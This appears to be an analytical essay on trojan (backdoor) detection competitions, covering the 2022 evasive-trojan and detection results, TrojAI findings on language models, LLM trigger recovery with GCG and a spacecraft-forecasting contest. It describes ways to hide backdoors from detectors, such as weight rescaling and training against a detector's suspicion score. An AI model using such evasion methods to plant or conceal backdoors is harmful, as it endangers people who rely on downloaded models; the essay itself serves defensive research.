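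d(D, D′) = sup_h ( E_D[h(x, y)] − E_D′[h(x, y)] )

Here h is any rule that gives each pair a number between 0 and 1, E is the average of those numbers under a distribution, and "sup" means the largest gap any rule can achieve. If the best rule flags 60% of the examples from the trojaned job and 10% of those from the clean job, the distance is 0.5. A distance of 0 means the two jobs are identical, and 1 means they are completely different.

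Tang and colleagues found that most existing attacks meant to be stealthy reduced this distance only slightly. In experiments on four datasets with six detectors, trojans with a smaller distance were harder to detect.

The winning entry may not have used this analysis, and the contest left little room for part of it. An unconstrained attacker could pick a trigger and target label that interfere as little as possible with the network's normal task. Entrants had to use the trigger and label in each specification, and the 97% rule largely fixed their networks' outputs when the trigger was present. They could only change how the networks behaved without the trigger and how the trojan was represented inside them.

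### The case for hosting an attack track

The organisers themselves raised the main objection to the track, writing in their report that it brought up questions about ethical disclosure and the value of "gain-of-function research". The term comes from virology, where it means making a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

The organisers defended the track partly by citing the field's record of neutralising new attacks. But defences come after attacks, and anyone who accepts a trojaned network in the meantime has no protection. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues also suggests that inspecting the finished model may never be an effective defence against some attacks. The organisers argued that defenders should at least know who could mount such attacks and how to limit the damage.

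The organisers also said they had designed the competition for researchers and released resources that would help later work on defence. However, attackers can download the same resources. The rules encouraged winners to publish their methods, code and models, with no exception for the evasive track.

Later research on language models gives the organisers' position some support. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) made trojans harder for existing detectors to find in many of their tests just by changing ordinary training settings. An attacker could discover this by trial and error without a competition, so keeping such weaknesses quiet would mainly leave defenders uninformed. Yan and colleagues acknowledged that others could misuse their findings, but argued that discussing the weaknesses openly was essential to progress.

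### Detectors that the track left out

The scores show that skilled teams could evade three particular detectors on small digit classifiers, even though one of the detectors learned from the teams' own networks. Tang and colleagues divide detection methods into those based on a model's outputs, its weights and its inputs. All three detectors run a network and examine its outputs, so the scoring used only methods from the first group.

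Teams therefore had no incentive to hide traces in the weights. A method could have changed the parameters of all 200 networks in a large and regular way without losing points, as long as the networks' outputs looked normal. The organisers also left Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers, and ABS, which tests individual neurons, out of the scoring, so teams could ignore how their trojans would fare against either.

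Entrants in the detection track had spent the summer analyzing the weights of networks, and in the final round they detected trojans built with NJUST's method almost without error.

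## Final round: detecting an entrant's evasive trojans

For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 new MNIST networks and used the NJUST team's method from the evasive track to put trojans in half of them. Half of those trojans had patch triggers and half had blended ones. Teams had to tell the trojaned networks from the clean ones without any labelled examples of NJUST's trojans.

### No training set and little time

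In the forum notice that came with the networks, the Trojan Detection Challenge organisers said they had left out a training set to evaluate detectors that teams had already built and to measure the effect of distribution shift, which occurs when a detector is trained on one kind of network and then tested on another. The triggers and target labels came from the same distribution as before, so the main difference was the method of inserting the trojan.

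Teams had clean MNIST networks to learn from, 125 in the detection track's training set and 200 in the evasive track's. A detector trained only on clean networks could flag any network that differed from them, whichever method had produced it. This would work if the final round's clean networks resembled the earlier ones, which seems likely, though the organisers don't say so.

The organisers uploaded the networks on 31 October 2022, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge dataset page. Submissions closed at 7pm US Central time on Friday 4 November, the deadline mmazeika (2022) gave entrants in *The Final Round has started*. The server showed this deadline as midnight UTC on 5 November. One entrant took this to mean the end of 5 November and asked for an extension after the round had closed, but mmazeika refused out of fairness to the others.

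Teams had about four days with the networks and could submit five times. The format followed that of the detection track's test phase, when the organisers had hidden the scores. The organisers stated on the competition server that the final leaderboard was "not intended for developing new detectors".

Teams could still adapt to the new networks in small ways. A team with several detectors could choose which ones to submit. The competition's general rules, on the Trojan Detection Challenge website, allowed clustering and pseudo-labelling on test networks and made no exception for the final round. A detector that already included such a step could have adapted to NJUST's trojans without being given labels.

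### The scores

Mazeika and colleagues report the AUROC figures below. The last column converts each figure into the number of misranked pairs out of 250,000, where each pair is one trojaned and one clean network.

| Detector | AUROC | Misranked pairs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Di Tang (joint 1st) | 100.00% | 0 |
| IUB (joint 1st) | 100.00% | 0 |
| Exness (3rd) | 99.7% | 750 |
| Neural Cleanse | 60.3% | 99,250 |
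| MNTD | 49.8% | 125,500 |
| ABS | 49.0% | 127,500 |

Both rankings were probably perfect, although a ranking with up to 12 misranked pairs would also score 100.00% after rounding. The organisers had planned to break ties with a second measure of ranking quality, the area under the precision-recall curve, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge page on the tracks. Two perfect rankings would tie on that measure too, which would explain why the NeurIPS workshop programme lists two first-place teams for this round.

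With 500 networks of each kind, a detector that guesses at random typically scores within about 1.8 points of 50%. MNTD and ABS scored inside that range. Neural Cleanse scored well outside it, so it detected some difference, though far too little to be useful. All three had scored higher in the detection track, but that track included three other image sources. In a closer comparison, Mazeika and colleagues found that all three did significantly worse on NJUST's trojans than on the organisers' own evasive ones.

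A detector with a perfect AUROC can still misclassify individual networks, and this matters more in the final round because the distribution of trojans changed. Suppose a detector scored every clean network below 0.2 in the detection track and every trojaned one above 0.8. A sensible user would set the cut-off at 0.5. If NJUST's trojaned networks then scored between 0.3 and 0.4, the ranking would still be perfect, but the cut-off would miss all 500. The published results don't show whether a cut-off chosen on the organisers' trojans would have worked on NJUST's.

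### Reading weights as a time series

IUB presumably stands for Indiana University Bloomington. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the team ran a deep time-series classifier directly on each network's parameters. Such classifiers normally label sequences of measurements, such as heartbeat recordings, as normal or abnormal. IUB treated a network's weights as the sequence. If the team used all the weights, the sequence for each MNIST network had about 210,000 values.

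The organisers don't describe the classifier's design, but most deep time-series classifiers slide short filters along the sequence. A filter with coefficients c₁ to cₖ computes

yᵢ = max(0, c₁wᵢ + c₂wᵢ₊₁ + … + cₖwᵢ₊ₖ₋₁)

at each position i, where w is the list of weights. Further layers of filters then process these outputs, which is what makes the classifier "deep". At the end, it typically averages each filter's output over the whole sequence and computes a score from the averages. Training adjusts the coefficients until the scores separate clean networks from trojaned ones.

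Filters can detect patterns that summary statistics miss. Suppose the weights leading into one neuron are (0, 0.4, 0, 0.4) and those into another are (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4). Both lists have the same mean, spread and sorted values. A filter that subtracts each weight from the next and sets negative results to zero gives (0.4, 0, 0.4) for the first list and (0, 0.4, 0) for the second. These outputs average 0.27 and 0.13, so the classifier can tell the two neurons apart.

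Averaging over positions also reduces the problem that neurons have no natural order, a problem Huster and colleagues later solved by sorting the weights. Network files usually store the weights leading into one neuron side by side, so swapping two neurons moves their stretches of the sequence but leaves the pattern within each stretch intact. The swap also reorders the weights within each stretch of the next layer, so averaging only partly solves the problem.

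The final report on the TrojAI programme by Reese and colleagues includes a later account of weight analysis by IUB and the company Perspecta, which gives some idea of what the team may have used. The account names two time-series classifiers, InceptionTime and ROCKET. InceptionTime runs filters of several lengths in parallel to catch both short and long patterns. ROCKET uses a large set of random filters and trains only a simple linear classifier on their outputs, which makes it much faster. InceptionTime fits the organisers' description better because ROCKET is not a deep network.

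In that account, however, the classifiers take a list of features for each layer, rather than the raw weights used in the contest entry. These features include the usual summary statistics and histograms of the weights and of their absolute values. For convolutional layers, they also include the largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input.

The same account acknowledges that a weight classifier gives only a confidence level, whereas trigger inversion can produce a trigger as evidence. It suggests screening many networks quickly with weight analysis, then checking the suspicious ones by trigger inversion. Given Neural Cleanse's 60.3%, this second step would probably have failed often on NJUST's trojans, at least with the older search methods.

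### What is known about the other two detectors

No public description of Di Tang's detector is known. Mazeika and colleagues credit IUB's method with first place but don't say how the joint winner's method worked. The workshop had a talk on each method. Di Tang's list of selected *Publications* includes the joint competition report but no separate paper on the detector.

The same list includes several papers written with Zihao Wang, who co-wrote the competition report. The report lists Wang at Indiana University, and Wang was probably on the IUB team. Di Tang was apparently at the same university. The two perfect scores may therefore come from related ideas, although the teams entered separately.

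Exness probably used the same method as on MNIST in the detection track, simple regressors on summary statistics of the weights. The team said it had skipped the evasive track, so it had no practice in hiding trojans. If it did reuse those regressors, training them on crude statistics from the organisers' trojans was enough to rank NJUST's almost perfectly.

### How the same trojans could fool MNTD

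MNTD scored no more than 52.6% on NJUST's trojans in the evasive track, but in the final round two teams ranked every trojaned network made with the same method above every clean one. These results are compatible because MNTD and the other detectors used to score the evasive track use only a network's outputs, while IUB's detector used its weights.

Networks can have identical outputs and very different weights. Many networks are built from neurons that output max(0, w · x), where x is the input and w holds the incoming weights. The neuron's output is then multiplied by an outgoing weight v. For any positive number c,

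v · max(0, w · x) = (v/c) · max(0, c · w · x)

With c = 2, the incoming weights double and the outgoing weight halves, but the network's output for every possible image stays the same. MNTD therefore could not detect the change with any set of queries, though a detector that examines the weights could.

NJUST's method probably left a more complicated mark than this, but the organisers describe neither the method nor the mark. Unless the entrants' detectors adapted to the unlabelled networks, the mark must have resembled the one left by the organisers' own training method, because the detectors carried over so well. As in the detection track, the mark may have come from the training procedure rather than from the trojans themselves.

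The final round adds only weak support for Mazeika and colleagues' view that it is hard to insert trojans without leaving a mark on the parameters, because NJUST had no incentive to avoid leaving one. It more strongly supports their other conclusion, that a trojan's success in evading existing detectors is little assurance that it will evade new ones.

### Why the organisers used NJUST's method

The organisers had announced that they would use the first-place method from the evasive track. Di Tang won that track, but the final round used the method from NJUST, which came second. The organisers' descriptions of this method vary. They called it "the winning submission" on the competition server and attributed it to "one of the winning teams" in the forum notice. Their report describes it as the winning method in one place and as one of the top three in another.

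Elsewhere in the report, Mazeika and colleagues call all three top entries in the evasive track "winning methods", so NJUST's could be a winning method without having come first. Neither the report nor the public announcements give a reason for the departure from the plan.

One possible explanation is that the organisers had to start training before they knew the final order. On 27 October, four days before the networks appeared, mmazeika wrote that they were still verifying submissions to finalise the rankings. They may also have worried about the flaw in the evasive track's scoring, which rewarded AUROCs below 50%. Di Tang's 49.3% was the only winning score below that level, and a corrected measure might have put NJUST first.

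The organisers may also have avoided Di Tang's models for fairness, since Di Tang also entered the final round and would have had an advantage in detecting trojans made with a familiar method. But they had already addressed this by barring the evasive track's winner from final-round prizes, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge FAQ. It is unclear whether the ban still applied, since they didn't use Di Tang's models. First prize was $3,000, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge prizes page.

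The choice also means the final round's scores measure only how well detectors found NJUST's trojans. Di Tang's and HRI's trojans evaded the same three detectors about as well, but they may have changed the weights in different ways, and the competition did not test the final round's detectors on them.

### A single exchange between attack and defence

The evasive track closed on 24 October (Trojan Detection Challenge, *Evasive Trojans Track*, 2022), nine days before submissions opened for the final round. NJUST had to finalize its method without testing it against the detectors that later beat it. The defenders had also done most of their work without seeing NJUST's trojans, but they then had four days with the networks, and the attackers could not respond.

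A reply might not have been difficult. IUB's classifier was a neural network, so an attacker with a copy could calculate how each weight affected the suspicion score. The attacker could then train the trojaned network to minimise

L(θ) + λ · s(θ)

where θ is the network's weights, L is the usual penalty for failing on clean or triggered images, s is the suspicion score, and λ sets the importance of hiding. Xu and colleagues' attacker had used much the same approach to defeat a known copy of MNTD every time.

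An attacker might not need more training to evade detectors that use simple weight statistics. Each neuron of the kind described above has its own free scaling factor c, so the attacker could change the average size and spread of a layer's weights without changing the trojan or any output. A defender could respond by measuring the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which rescaling doesn't change, and the attacker would then have to change what the network computes.

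Attackers could also respond with larger changes. Reese and colleagues expect them to spread a trojan over several layers or add noise to the weights to imitate harmless variation. Huster and colleagues suggest that a trojan may be harder to find in a network with far more capacity than its task needs. Entrants in the evasive track could not have tried this, because the organisers had fixed the architecture.

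The final round measured the AUROC after one move by each side, when the attackers had prepared only for detectors based on outputs. It does not show whether attack or defence has the lasting advantage. To find that out, the organisers would have had to repeat the exchange until neither side could improve its result by changing its method. The AUROC at that equilibrium could be anywhere between 50% and 100%.

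## How far the scores carry beyond these networks

Someone who downloads an unfamiliar network has much less information than the entrants had. The detection track gave them hundreds of labelled examples with the same architectures as the networks they had to judge, and with trojans inserted by the same method. A defender without such a collection would have to make one. Reese and colleagues put the training time for one of TrojAI's simpler models, such as an image classifier, at 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training fifty of them, about the number Huster and colleagues' linear classifier needed to work well, would take 250 to 500 hours.

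A defender's own collection would also contain only the kinds of trojan they had thought of. Entrants knew that every trigger was either a patch or a blended pattern. In TrojAI's eleventh round, some triggers were small polygons and others were Instagram-style filters applied to the whole image. The detectors' accuracy was more than 20% lower when a trojaned network had no filter trigger.

Entrants also knew that half of the networks had trojans. Most of the winning teams used different methods for different image sources. Being able to do this is the least artificial of their advantages, since a defender can usually see a network's architecture and pick a matching detector, provided someone has already built one.

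The final round removed the labelled examples of the attack and changed little else. The two perfect scores therefore show that a detector can detect trojans inserted in a new way when the architecture, the images and the types of trigger stay the same.

### When trojans are rare

The share of trojaned networks in a public model library is presumably far below the challenge's one half. This changes what an alarm means. Let π be the share of networks with trojans, r the share of those that a detector catches (its recall) and f the share of clean networks that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is then

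πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to 100,000 networks and a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The shares of trojaned networks are only illustrative.

| Share of networks with trojans | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

If one network in 1,000 is trojaned, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. The error rates behind this estimate are realistic for a good detector. The final-layer detector by Yu and colleagues had similar rates, so about ten of every eleven of its alarms would also be false.

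AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common trojans are. Adding a million more clean networks of the same kind would leave it unchanged. AUROC also depends only loosely on the error rates at any one cut-off. A detector with 95% recall and 1% false alarms could have an AUROC anywhere from about 94% to 99.95%, and the top of that range is close to Exness's winning score.

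The perfect scores in the final round don't rule out many false alarms, because the test had only 500 clean networks. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of clean networks would have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 500. If one network in 1,000 had a trojan, six of every seven alarms from that detector would be false.

An alarm would still be useful. In the 1-in-1,000 case, it raises the chance that a network has a trojan from 0.1% to 9%, and the defender has about 1,100 networks to check instead of 100,000. A second detector with the same error rates could then reduce the 999 false alarms to about ten while keeping 90 of the 95 correct ones, but only if the two detectors make their mistakes on different networks.

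### Clean networks that many detectors flag

TrojAI's results suggest that detectors often make the same mistakes. Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector from the programme's first twelve numbered rounds, leaving out the weakest, and counted the clean test networks that at least half of the teams misjudged. In nine of the rounds, these made up 4–14% of the clean networks (36 of 252 in the fifth round, for example). The other three rounds had only one or two such networks each.

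These counts also imply a minimum false-alarm rate. If at least half of the teams flagged 4% of the clean networks, the average team flagged at least 2% of them. If the figure is 14%, the minimum is 7%. If one network in 1,000 had a trojan, only 1–5% of the alarms from a detector with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 2–7% would be correct. Reese and colleagues counted any network with a score above 0.5 as flagged, so a better cut-off might reduce the false alarms.

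They suspected that some of these networks had natural trojans, weaknesses that arise in ordinary training and act like planted ones. In several rounds, the misjudged networks had undergone stronger adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. In other rounds, many of them had trained on the same one or two datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, so the cause remains unclear.

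The programme's testers looked for natural trojans directly by searching for patches that would fool the traffic-sign classifiers in the eleventh round. They used three patch sizes, placed each patch either on the sign or in the background, and ran every search five times. On some trojaned networks, they found the planted trigger. Otherwise, patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned networks. Large patches nearly always succeeded, but patches of the size and position used for planted triggers worked at most 80% of the time, while the planted triggers themselves worked almost every time.

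Planted triggers were more reliable than accidental ones of the same kind, which partly supports the distinction between clean and trojaned networks that the 2022 scores depend on.

### Detectors outside their own test round

The TrojAI programme ran for years and used different networks over time, so its testers could check whether a detector built for one set worked on another. They took the detectors from three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the networks from the other two rounds.

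Most detectors did worse on networks from other rounds than on those from their own. The ARM-UCSD team's December detectors did well on December's networks but poorly on those from August and February. The TrinitySRITrojAI team's February detectors did well only on February's networks. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers improved with practice. Its August detectors failed on the February networks, but some of its February detectors also did well on August's networks and reasonably on December's. By February, the team had worked on all three kinds of network.

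The testers also compared the February detectors' results on three sets of networks: the training set, the test set behind the public leaderboard, and a set that teams could not submit to. Three early Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detectors did very well on the training set and poorly on the other two, which suggests that they had memorised peculiarities of the training networks. The team's next version did worse on the training set and better on the other two. Scores on the leaderboard set were not much better than on the third set, so teams had apparently not used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the hidden answers. This is weak evidence that teams did not do so in the 2022 challenge either, since it capped test submissions.

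NIST warns on its *Results* page that TrojAI scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't show a detector's general quality. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier failed in TrojAI's round 13, which suggests that the same caution applies to the 2022 challenge's scores.

### Which changes matter most

Reese and colleagues also examined which properties of a network made the better detectors fail. For each detector, they trained a decision tree to predict from a network's settings, such as its architecture or learning rate, whether the detector would judge it correctly. They then calculated how much each setting contributed to the tree's predictions.

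In the February 2021 round, architecture shifted accuracy by an average of only 0.54 percentage points across 14 detectors and 288 networks. The average effect was also small in the September 2022 round, with 96 detectors and 216 networks, but some teams' accuracy varied widely between architectures. Perspecta-IUB, for instance, judged 95% of ResNet-50 networks correctly, 77% of vision transformers and 67% of MobileNet v2 networks. IUB's perfect score in the challenge's final round involved only one architecture.

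Training settings often had a larger effect. In an August 2022 round on networks that locate objects in images, detectors correctly classified 94% of the networks trained for fewer than four epochs (passes through the training data) and 75% of those trained for longer. They correctly classified 85% of networks trained with higher learning rates and 68% of those trained with the lowest. A defender can read the architecture from a downloaded file but often has no reliable record of how the network was trained.

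These figures are associations, and the effects of settings that vary together are hard to separate. The February 2021 round's settings allowed about 900 million combinations, of which the analysis covered about 300. Some effects also reversed between rounds. Trojaned networks with low accuracy were harder to detect in the 2021 round, but high accuracy made detection harder in the September 2022 round. The results still give a reason to doubt that detection would remain near-perfect if the training procedure changed, since the 2022 detection track held that procedure constant within each source.

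### Trojans that work only some of the time

A real attacker might accept a much lower success rate than the 97% the evasive track required, because a trojan that works one time in four can still do damage if the attacker can keep trying or if many people use the network. Such a trojan may also need fewer poisoned training examples and could be harder to detect.

The TrojAI testers examined this with networks that the programme had trained but left out of its official tests because their trojans were too unreliable. In a question-answering round, they measured attack success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the network's answer to a triggered question matches the one the attacker intended. The official networks had to score above 0.75, while most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The testers ran every submitted detector on both groups, and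 the median fall in AUC from the official networks to the rejected ones was less than 0.05.

Scores were much less stable in a similar test on larger language models. Four detectors had each reached a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the official test set of 12 networks, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 networks with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance. With so few networks in each set, neither the perfect scores nor the drop is a precise estimate. Together, the two experiments suggest that high attack success was not essential to detection in 2022, but that this may depend on the kind of network.

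### Detecting trojans in language models

The TrojAI programme's last language-model detection round, in October 2024, used models trained to follow instructions, and no detector reached an AUC of 0.6. The detectors' cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, was above 1.0. That is worse than the score of about 0.69 a detector would get by giving every model a 50% chance of having a trojan.

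In their 2026 account of the programme, Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the defender has reference examples. In large and complex models, a trojan changes the weights too little to stand out statistically. This limits the most surprising finding of 2022, that simple statistics of the weights could expose almost every trojan. The challenge's MNIST networks had about 210,000 parameters, while the programme's testers studied language models including a version of Llama 2 with seven billion.

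According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach as models grew, but there are too many possible text inputs for traditional detection methods. They list models above seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas the programme did not cover.

The programme's testers had more success with a different task, recognising when a known trojan is active. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. For each trojan in 40 language models, they recorded the activations at the end of texts with and without the trigger, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They scored a new text by how far its activations lay along that direction. To check that the probe was not just recognising the trigger's last word, they repeated the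 test with that word inserted into the clean texts.

With the best layer chosen for each trojan, the probes had a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. They did best when the model was trained to produce the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, averaging 0.998, compared with 0.865 when the text could come at any later point. The signal usually reached full strength by about the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

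These results support the 2022 finding that trojans leave detectable traces inside a network, at least while they are active. The results don't help much with an unknown model, because the testers needed the trigger to train each probe. A defender who already knows the trigger can block it more simply by filtering the input.

### Inputs that work without being the planted trigger

The challenge returned in 2023 with a language-model edition, which tested trigger recovery more directly than the patch-locating contest had. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), each of the two tracks used a single Pythia model, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other with 6.9 billion. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs.

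One trigger was an ordinary sentence about investing income, and its output was a command that would tamper with a computer's command-line program. Entrants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

The organisers averaged two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measured how closely the model's output matched the harmful text when given an entrant's proposed trigger. Recall measured how closely the proposed triggers matched the planted ones. For each planted trigger, the server found the most similar proposal, then averaged these similarities. Both scores used BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. A team could therefore get a perfect REASR with gibberish that produced the right output.

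| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team's version of GCG | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, public code | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | Not reported |

The winning team could make the model produce the harmful outputs almost every time, but its recall was no better than that of random sentences. Random sentences score above zero because they share some short word sequences with the planted triggers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the track with the smaller model, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no team identified the planted triggers.

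Straznickas and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for an input by replacing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the method estimates which replacements at each position would most increase the probability of the desired output, tries a sample of the best candidates and keeps the best one. The search usually gives equal weight to every token of the output, but one wrong token is enough to make the model diverge from the desired output, so they gave more weight to whichever token was currently least likely. By also tuning the search settings, they cut the average time per output from 120 seconds to 17.

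They also found a reason for the low recall. Searches that started at a planted trigger often moved away from it, because a slightly different input produced the harmful output with higher probability. This happened with about two-thirds of the planted triggers they tested in the final version of the smaller model, and with 94.5% in an earlier version. The organisers had trained the final models to resist such searches, which may explain the lower rate.

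This supports the 2022 conclusion that finding a trojan's exact trigger is much harder than finding what it does, and extends it to language models. Finding triggers may be harder still outside a competition. As Straznickas and colleagues point out, entrants knew the harmful outputs, had some of the triggers and could compare the trojaned model with the original. They also thought that detecting tampering would probably be much easier than recovering the triggers. The 2023 edition did not test detection, so it neither supports nor undermines the near-perfect detection scores from 2022.

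### Better recovery in spacecraft forecasting models

A competition run by the European Space Agency in 2025 had a more encouraging result. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, planted triggers in models that forecast spacecraft telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground. Each trigger was a short pattern added to up to three measurement channels. When it appeared in the recent data, the model repeated the same pattern in its forecast. An attacker could use this to make ground controllers expect a manoeuvre or fault that would not happen.

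Entrants received 45 models, all fine-tuned from one clean model that they also had. They had the clean training data too, and knew the length of the triggers and that the forecast would copy them. For each model, they had to reconstruct all 225 values of the trigger, 75 in each channel. The score was the average error as a fraction of the trigger's range, with the error for any single value capped at 1:

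error = (1/225) · Σᵢ min(|yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / range, 1)

Here yᵢ is a true value and ŷᵢ is the entrant's estimate. For a trigger whose values run from −0.05 to 0.05, the range is 0.1, so missing every value by 0.01 gives an error of 0.1. The final ranking used the average error over 30 of the 45 models.

| Entry | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| AmbrosM (1st) | 0.044 |
| ESA Sports (2nd) | 0.051 |
| Organisers' adaptation of Neural Cleanse | 0.150 |
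| All values set to zero | 0.173 |

An all-zero submission did fairly well because most triggers left at least one channel untouched. The winner's error was about a quarter of the all-zero submission's, and most of its reconstructions closely resembled the true triggers. Few other teams came near this result, and only half of the 217 teams beat the all-zero submission.

The way these trojans work probably explains much of the success, because the output contains a copy of the trigger. The winner took advantage of this with a simple step. If f is the trojaned model, X some clean data and δ a guess at the trigger, the change in the forecast is

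G(δ) = f(X + δ) − f(X)

For the true trigger T, G(T) is approximately T. If a guess δ is already close to T, replacing it with G(δ) can bring it closer, and the entrant can repeat this until the guess stops changing. The winner first tried 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, and improved the best by trial and error and gradient descent. The full procedure took about 13 hours for all 45 models.

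No such copy exists in an image classifier, where an output of "7" reveals nothing about where the patch is or what it looks like. The competition therefore limits the 2022 conclusion about trigger recovery without contradicting it, since exact recovery can be feasible when the attacker's chosen output reveals the trigger. The small number of people working on locating the patches may also have played a part. Kotowski and colleagues count only five teams in the 2022 analysis track, compared with 18 in detection.

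Even in the space competition, some triggers had no sharply defined answer. One was a brief burst of waves, and its model responded almost as strongly when the burst came slightly earlier or later. The top three teams all recovered the shape but placed it a little off-centre. Kotowski and colleagues warn that they tested only one type of attack, with mostly simple shapes and a fixed trigger length. They expect the leading methods to scale poorly when the trigger length is unknown or the delay before the response varies.

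The organisers included one control of the kind missing from the 2022 report. They fine-tuned a model on clean data without a trigger to see whether teams would report a trojan that wasn't there. The model puzzled many teams. ESA Sports set its answer to zero by hand after its search repeatedly failed to settle on a trigger, while the winner's procedure stopped early and also returned zero. One clean model is not enough to estimate how often these methods would raise a false alarm.
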